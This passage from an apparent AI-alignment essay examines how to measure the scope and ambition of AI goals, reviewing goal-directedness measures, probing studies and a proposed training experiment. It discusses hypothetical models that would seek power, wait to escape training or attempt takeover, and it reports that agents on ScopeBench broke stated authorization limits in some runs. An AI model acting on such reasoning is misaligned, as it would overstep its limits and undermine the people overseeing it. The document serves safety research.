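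*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the broader hypothesis that many kinds of minds will converge on the same concepts, arguing that they do so only if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. In one of its examples, a player moves a cursor around a grid of 36 pixels and can turn individual pixels black or white. One player gets a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. The other gets a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the central square. If both players have to use short programs, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second will develop "rim" and "middle". The two goals are equally broad in the evaluator's terms, since each depends on all 36 pixels, but the players describe them with different concepts.

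A reply in the comments refines the hypothesis to say that a narrow or weak agent may use only some of the natural concepts, but an agent that becomes generally capable will need nearly all of them. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but found both concepts useful once they had the technology. The post's author then asks about an agent whose goal is for particular atoms to be in particular positions. According to the reply, this agent would still use natural concepts such as temperature, because planning with them takes much less computation. But it would use them as means to its goal, which would still be about the atoms. A list of the natural concepts in an agent's model is therefore better evidence of how it plans than of what it cares about for its own sake.

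*Abstractions are not Natural* suggests that it might be possible to prove that an agent can achieve a goal only if the goal can be stated in natural variables. Evaluators could then ignore the goal about atoms, since no agent could do much to achieve it. The post doesn't cite a proof, and any such result would have to be weaker than this, because a careful engineer can engrave a plaque.

### How much a goal would gain from more power

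If evaluators want to count outcomes because they worry that broad goals give AI systems reason to seek power, they can instead try to measure that reason directly. Carlsmith calls a goal more *ambitious* the more it would benefit from very large amounts of power, and he thinks this is close to what Ngo, Chan and Mindermann mean by broad scope.

Carlsmith contrasts a model whose goal is at least one paperclip with a model whose goal is as many paperclips as possible. The first can make a dozen today, so it would gain little from a takeover. If a successful takeover would let the second make 10⁷⁰ paperclips, even a minuscule chance of success is worth more to it than a dozen today.

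One way to put a number on ambition is to let V be the highest expected utility an agent can get with a given amount of resources, and calculate:

ambition = (V with all resources − V with present resources) / (V with all resources − V with none)

Suppose one van gives the dispatch agent a 99 per cent chance of meeting G1, and unlimited resources would make delivery certain. With one van, the ambition of G1 is 0.01. If there are 1,000 parcels and a van carries 50, an agent that wants as many delivered as possible gets 5 per cent of the available value from one van, so its ambition is 0.95. The formula doesn't count anything. Recoding or splitting states into finer ones doesn't change these figures, provided the agent still expects the same results from the same plans. Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change them either.

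However, ambition can be high when a goal's scope is narrow, and low when it is broad. The goal of displaying as many digits of π as possible on one screen concerns only that screen, but the agent could always use another computer. The goal that at least one household in a country has electricity tonight depends on 20 million homes, but more resources would help the agent practically not at all. Ambition may still be the better guide to whether an agent will try to take over, but it doesn't measure how much of the world the goal is about.

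The level of ambition that makes power worth seeking also depends on the agent's other options. Carlsmith notes that if the training environment doesn't allow a model to make any paperclips, waiting for a chance to escape may be the best plan even for a model that wants only one. In the formula, V with present resources is then zero, so even the most modest goal has an ambition of 1. Carlsmith also finds it unclear how ambitious some ordinary goals are, such as curing cancer or developing good lie detectors for neural networks, partly because people might be able to break these goals into more modest pieces.

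### Tasks and endless re-checking

Developers might try to limit AI systems' ambition by giving them only bounded jobs. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by optimizing a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" isn't a task, because more effort always brings a better result.

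Limits on space and time don't guarantee a limit on effort. Arbital's example is the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick has to finish by 1 p.m., and its utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full and 0 otherwise. Even when the cauldron looks full, the broomstick can't be completely certain that it is, because its cameras or its memory could be faulty. Each extra bucket of water slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full enough, so a broomstick that maximizes expected utility will keep adding water for as long as it can.

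Arbital suggests that the broomstick should instead accept any plan that has at least a 95 per cent chance of filling the cauldron. A plan with a 99.9 per cent chance is then no better than one with 95 per cent, so no series of ever better plans leads to the flood. This makes the goal a task, but the broomstick still isn't safe, because flooding the workshop and destroying the world after 1 p.m. are both acceptable plans. Another part of the system, such as one that tries to save as much memory as possible, may also have no limit on its effort.

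The philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised the same problem in 2014 for goals that seem just as harmless. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one chapter of his book, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, the agent always gains more by becoming more certain that there really are ten than by stopping. Bostrom calls the result *infrastructure profusion*, in which the AI diverts most resources to infrastructure at humanity's expense. The formula may give such a goal an ambition of only 0.001, but any figure above zero is enough to keep an agent acting if it has nothing else to do and loses nothing by acting.

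Carlsmith replies that seeking power usually has downsides. Many people could use a billion dollars, but few try to start billion-dollar companies, though they would cross the street to collect a cheque for that amount. He thinks Bostrom's stories make most sense for a superintelligence that could gain power that easily, with no obstacles or trade-offs. Suppose a weaker model is 99.9 per cent certain to make its paperclip if it starts now. If it first tries to take over a factory, there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will shut it down before it has made anything. Controlling the factory could raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the attempt risks about ten times as much as it could gain.

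Gallow similarly distinguishes what would be valuable for an agent to have from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. He also questions the common assumption that a superintelligence could gain power with few drawbacks. A drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the assumption already presupposes something about the agent's desires. His objection seems right, but the chance of failure is also a drawback, and it probably does fall as an agent becomes more capable.

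In one of Gallow's examples, an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own intelligence would only delay the milk, so it has no reason to do either. One reply is that the agent could deliver the milk first and then turn the Earth into computers to check that it had. Carlsmith's point about downsides is also weaker here, because the agent no longer has to risk the delivery to check it.

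Re-checking is useful to the agent only if it could still correct a mistake. If the goal is to deliver the milk "as soon as possible", it always can, because late milk is better than none. If the goal is to deliver it within the next ten minutes, nothing the agent does after that can affect whether it succeeds. The goal therefore needs a definite deadline as well as a limit on scale. A deadline doesn't rule out drastic measures during the ten minutes. Arbital's point about certainty also applies to deadlines, since an agent that can't be completely sure the deadline has passed keeps a tiny reason to continue, so the goal also needs a certainty threshold, such as 95 per cent.

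Some people would extend this argument to repeated goals, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year. Converting the planet into computers to re-check this year's total might provoke people to resist or cause a geological disaster, and either could stop production next year. Both seem more likely than a mistake that has survived thousands of recounts, so the agent should stop counting and start on the next batch. The argument is plausible for an agent that people can still stop. But an agent that cares about every future year has the same reason to secure its supplies and its own future as the ice-cream eater that cares about every later period. That reason could become stronger as resistance becomes less of a threat.

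### Ambition and what the agent believes

Measuring ambition avoids counting states, but the measure still depends on the agent's world model, because each V in the formula is an expected utility based on what the agent believes resources can do. Suppose an agent wants to end all infectious disease but believes that epidemics are entirely a matter of chance. It expects no benefit from laboratories, money or computers, so V is the same with all resources as with none, and the goal has no measurable ambition. If the agent then learns how vaccines work, the goal's measured ambition rises sharply, although the goal hasn't changed.

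Learning can also reduce ambition. If the dispatch agent discovers a courier that guarantees delivery for a few euros, it may have little use for more vans, even if its goal is to deliver 1,000 parcels. An agent that already believes one resource is useful may also learn that others are. For example, an agent that has never heard of money assigns it no value, but may later find that money buys almost everything it was trying to get directly.

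The list of resources can bring back the old problem. Gallow points out that if power is an agent's ability to achieve its ends, what counts as power depends on those ends. For example, a forest can be useful to one agent and an obstacle to another. Some researchers instead define power as the number of options available, which doesn't require knowing the agent's goal. But this means counting again, and the count depends on whether the person listing the options treats seven kinds of tea as seven options or one.

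An evaluator could calculate V using their own beliefs about what resources can do, instead of the agent's. The result would then not change as the agent learned. But it would overestimate the present danger from an agent that doesn't know what a laboratory is for, and underestimate the danger from one that has discovered a use for computers that the evaluator hasn't.

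## Whether goal scope can be read from a trained system

Applying any of the measures so far requires knowing the system's goal and the ontology in which it is written. We could stipulate both for the dispatch agent. A trained neural network has no explicit specification of either, so an evaluator has to infer them from the network's behavior or its internal activations.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

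*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's test for attributing goals. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The causal model has three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse moves, and whether it gets the cheese. The cheese's position affects the other two, and the move also affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Suppose the mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation goes as follows:

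1. Choose a utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of success that a mouse could have, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does.
3. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is the policy that moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.
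4. Compare its predictions with random guesses.

If d is the system's choice, o is what it knows when it chooses, N is the number of options and q is one of the policies from step 2, then for a single decision:

MEG = the largest value, over all q, of the average of log₂ q(d | o) − log₂(1/N)

With several decisions, one adds up their terms before taking the average. For the mouse, the first term averages 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72, and the second is −1, so MEG is about 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and get 0.19.) A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always runs away from it. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. These bits measure evidence of a goal, not how demanding or broad the goal is. An agent that makes a hundred yes-or-no choices about one parcel could score up to 100 bits.

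An evaluator often won't know which utility function to try. MacDermott and colleagues therefore also define MEG for a set of target variables, as the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. The mouse example has effectively only three such functions to compare: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it or doesn't care.

This version seems well suited to measuring goal scope. An evaluator could score different sets of variables and take the smallest set with the highest score as the variables the goal concerns. Suppose the dispatch agent decides separately whether to send each of its three parcels, and every parcel it sends arrives. If its goal is G1, it sends parcel 1 and flips a coin for each of the other two. It scores 1 bit for parcel 1 alone and 1 bit for all three parcels together, so the method gives the correct variable count, 1.

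But suppose the agent leaves parcels 2 and 3 in the depot because doing nothing is its default. A utility function that ranks the state 100 above all others now predicts all three choices, so the full set of parcels scores 3 bits. The agent appears to want parcels 2 and 3 to stay in the depot, even though it may not care where they are.

The method can also miss part of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for anything the system can't influence. An agent that wants a distant war to end but can't affect it therefore has zero MEG with respect to the war, even though the war is within its terminal reach.

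### Near and far targets

MEG has a more general difficulty with causal reach. Suppose a decision affects a far variable only through some near variables, so that once we know the near ones, knowing the decision adds no information about the far one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the system then scores at least as high for the near variables as for the far one. This is because we can give each near state a utility equal to the average utility of what follows from it, and a goal with these utilities leads to exactly the same choices as the goal about the far variable.

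In the chain from dispatch order to van to doorstep, an agent that cares only about the doorstep scores at least as high for the van as for the doorstep. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this makes goals easier to detect, because an agent directed towards next week must also be directed towards tomorrow, so nobody has to look arbitrarily far ahead. But this is a serious drawback for measuring scope. An agent's actions during a training episode usually affect later events only through the state of the world when the episode ends, so a beyond-episode goal will look at least as much like a goal about that final state.

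The scores for a near target and a more distant one may be the same. If a van delivers the parcel 90 per cent of the time, an agent that always sends a van scores 1 bit for the van and 1 bit for the doorstep, whichever it cares about. In the extreme case, the target is the system's own actions. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score for this target, because some utility function ranks exactly those actions highest. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would therefore tell us little.

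The measure can favour a far target if the agent has more than one route to it. Suppose the road is open on half the days. A van gets through only when it is open, a bicycle courier works only when it is closed, and the agent always picks the one that will work. The agent scores 1 bit for the doorstep. It scores 0 for the van, because it sends the van on half the days and no fixed preference about vans predicts which half. An evaluator who wants to know how far a goal extends should therefore break the usual link between near and far variables and see which one the agent follows. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour, but leave this to future work.

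### What the CliffWorld experiments found

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach another without stepping onto a cliff between them. Wind pushes it an extra square towards the cliff 30 per cent of the time. The reward is 10 on a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

One experiment enlarged the goal region and calculated the best policy for each size. It then measured MEG for the true reward and for the best utility function that a small neural network found in training. The figures are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

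| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal became easier, the score for the true reward fell by about half, while the score for the best utility function found by the search hardly changed. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares therefore predicts the agent better than the true reward does. The highest-scoring goal can thus be narrower than the real one, because an agent has no reason to visit the parts of its goal that are harder to reach. The search is also imperfect, since with one goal square it found no function that scored as well as the true reward.

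In the other experiment, the policies took a random action some fraction of the time. When that fraction rose from 10 to 90 per cent, MEG fell from 2.4 to 0.008 for the true reward and from 26.1 to 0.09 for the best-scoring function found. A measure of goal-directedness should fall as actions become more random. But even at 10 per cent, the best-scoring function was clearly not the reward that defined success in the environment.

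MEG also depends on which variables the evaluator tries and how finely the evaluator divides them, another instance of frame-dependence. If a policy is strongly directed towards something the evaluator didn't think to include, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues propose, but haven't tried, using a network's own hidden states as the target variables, which would at least start from the system's description of the world.

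### A language model's map of a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for an agent's internal description of its world. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move one step at a time to a goal square in a grid. The model received the whole grid as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from no internal walls to a full maze.

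The model made more mistakes in larger and denser grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. Its behaviour therefore seems to depend little on how the same problem is laid out, which gives some support for attributing a goal to it.

The model did respond to things outside its stated goal. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. It may value keys for their own sake, in which case its goal depends on one more variable than the prompt mentions, or it may mistakenly expect the key to be useful, in which case the key is only a means. The results are consistent with either explanation.

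To find the model's internal map, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. Each probe also received the coordinates of a square and predicted whether that square contained the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the grid. A probe that could learn non-linear patterns was correct about 70 per cent of the time, and 75.7 per cent of the time on the 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs, was correct 39.1 per cent of the time on the same grids.

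The better probe found 83 to 99 per cent of goal squares, but it also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best guess for the goal or the agent was on average less than two steps from the right square, even in the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls. After the model had reasoned about its next move, overall accuracy dropped from 75 to 60 per cent.

These maps explain some of the model's errors. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the grid the probe decoded. An evaluator who judged the model only by the real grid could wrongly conclude that it was not pursuing the goal, when it was acting on an inaccurate map.

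Blurring the goal's location greatly changes any count of states. Being on one particular square of a 15 by 15 grid is 1 possibility in 225, or 7.8 bits. If the model's internal states distinguish the goal only to within one step, 5 squares count as the goal and the figure falls to 5.5 bits. If they distinguish it only to within two steps, 13 squares count and the figure falls to 4.1 bits. The variable count is less sensitive, since a blurred position is still one position. It is unclear whether to use the map from before the model reasons or the poorer one from afterwards, although the prompt gives the same goal throughout.

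Even then, these counts might not use the model's own categories. The researchers chose the coordinates and the five labels, so the probes show how much of that scheme the model's activity contains, and can't reveal a category nobody thought of. Some of the imprecision may also come from the probes. The model's moves matched the best moves in the real grid more often than the best moves in the decoded grid, so the model probably has more exact information somewhere else.

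Arghal and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity to see whether its moves changed. Altering a single layer at the kind of position where the probes worked had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it outputs a move. A probe may therefore find information at a position where the model does not use it.

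### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that behaviour alone can reveal a great deal about what an agent has learned. They consider an agent that accepts many different goals of up to n steps, such as reaching state A and then state B, and achieves each with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. They show how to use the agent's choices to work out the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

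One method gives the agent either-or goals and observes which option it pursues. For example, an evaluator might ask a dispatch agent to bring about one of two results: at most eight of the next ten vans arrive, or at least nine do. If the agent must commit to one with its first action, that action shows which result is more likely. Repeating this with other numbers narrows down the probability that a van arrives.

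If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose vans arrive 90 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 11 steps, the estimate is within about 14 percentage points of the truth, and with 101 steps, within 4.5 points. An agent that is good at long tasks must therefore have learned how its environment works. Richens and colleagues prove that this result doesn't extend to agents that only pursue immediate outcomes, because even an optimal agent of that kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

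They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

However, the theorem assumes the ontology. The evaluator lists the states, defines every goal in terms of them, and learns only how likely the agent's actions are to lead from one state to another. If the list contains only the dispatch agent's eight states, the method can't discover that the agent also distinguishes damp parcels from dry ones. Relabelling the states relabels the recovered table too, so the table doesn't show whether the agent thinks in terms of parcels or of matches between parcels. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the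 whole state, which rules out the latent variables that people's values mostly concern.

The method also requires the evaluator to give the agent its goals. Richens and colleagues contrast this with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of the environment. Someone who wants to measure the scope of an unknown goal may have only the behaviour. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between an agent's world model and its real environment strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals.

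The theorem recovers how the environment really behaves, which may differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers the agent's beliefs if we assume instead that the agent performs well according to its own model. That version is closer to what measuring goal scope requires, but it still uses the evaluator's list of states.

### When one network matches many algorithms

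Access to a network's internals may not be enough to determine which variables it uses. Researchers often test this with *causal abstraction*, which compares the network with a simpler algorithm. They run the network on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Since a network rarely stores each variable in its own neuron, they first use an *alignment map* to translate the internal state into new variables, then translate it back after the copying.

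Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is uninformative if any map is allowed, because under certain assumptions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it. The main assumptions are that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps, that every layer preserves all the information in the input, and that each layer can lead to every output.

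Language models also matched an algorithm for a task they couldn't do, which was to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to" with the right name. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialized models, which had not yet learned anything. It could also match fully trained models that were too small to have learned the task, though less accurately.

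The two suppliers' dispatch agents both have the goal that parcel 2 arrives, and they behave identically, but one uses the delivery variables and the other uses the recoded ones. With an unrestricted map, an evaluator could find either set of variables in either network, and so could report a variable count of 1 or 2 for either agent. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly argues that even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

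The usual answer is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that in the largest language model they tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, so this restriction excludes many false matches. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much its linear maps can magnify their inputs. But networks may store some information non-linearly. In the grid experiment, a linear reading would have missed much of what the better probe found.

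*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. In its hypothetical example, a neuron added to a language model registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but has no outgoing connections and so affects nothing. A linear map can combine this neuron with the part of the model that makes verbs singular or plural. Under the standard test, the subject's gender then appears to control the verb. The paper also reports such spurious features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Similarly, a map could combine a dispatch agent's record of a parcel's dampness with whatever makes the agent send a van, and dampness would wrongly add to the variable count.

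*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers what else could rule out contrived maps. It finds little wrong with them if the aim is only to control a network, because even a strange map provides perfect control in principle. But control isn't enough for measuring scope, since two maps could both provide it and give different counts. The paper also discusses three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can be wrong. The extra neuron fails the second condition because removing it changes nothing.

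An evaluator could fix the type of map in advance, run the same test on an untrained network, and see what happens when the supposed variable is removed. The evaluator could also test the map on new cases. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on some names failed when tested on others. These checks can expose many false matches, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

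### An experiment that would measure goal scope

None of these studies measures how much of the world a goal covers or tracks this coverage during training. *ScopeBench*, by Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), uses "scope" to mean what an agent is authorized to do. It tests whether agents obey stated limits when they can complete a security task only by breaking them. The eight models tested stayed within the limits in 34.4 to 86.7 per cent of runs.

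A direct experiment could use a simulated version of the delivery firm and train three groups of agents, all with a small penalty for using fuel:

- The local group sees parcels at many depots, but only its own three earn a reward.
- The global group sees the same parcels, and all of them earn a reward.
- The open group sees only three parcels during training, so its reward fits both readings of "all parcels".

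The local and global groups would show whether the test works, because we have a good idea of what their goals should be. The open group would show what a goal becomes when training doesn't determine its scope.

The researchers would publish their list of variables before training. They would then offer each agent the chance to use a litre of fuel to change one parcel's status, with everything else fixed, and count the parcels for which it accepts. The trials should include cases in which every other parcel has arrived. If an agent gains only when all 1,000 parcels arrive, parcel 1 makes a difference in just one of the 2^999 possible arrangements of the others, so researchers who chose arrangements at random would almost certainly conclude that the agent cares about none of the parcels.

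To distinguish an agent's ends from its means, the researchers would also break links that held during training. If the delivery log no longer matches which parcels are on the doorsteps, an agent that cares about the log will spend effort changing the log, while one that cares about deliveries will spend effort moving the parcel. Both agents would first need to experience the broken link without receiving any reward that could teach them a new goal.

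The open group would then learn about the other 997 parcels, also without reward. Researchers would repeat the test on copies of each agent saved at regular intervals, and check each time whether the agent can predict what happens to the new parcels. Without this check, an agent that ignores parcel 412 because it hasn't learned how to deliver it would look the same as one whose goals don't include that parcel.

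A sensible first step would be to test agents built like PlaNet, which have a separate reward model. The researchers could put the same pairs of states into the reward model and compare its rankings with what the agent pays for. If the two disagreed even in this simple case, the researchers would have little reason to trust the payment test on a language model, which allows no such check. If they agreed, the open group's count would show how its goal had generalized. A count that stayed at 3 would mean that the agents had learned to care about their own depot, while a rise towards 1,000 would mean that the goal had broadened along with the concept of a parcel, as Ngo expects.
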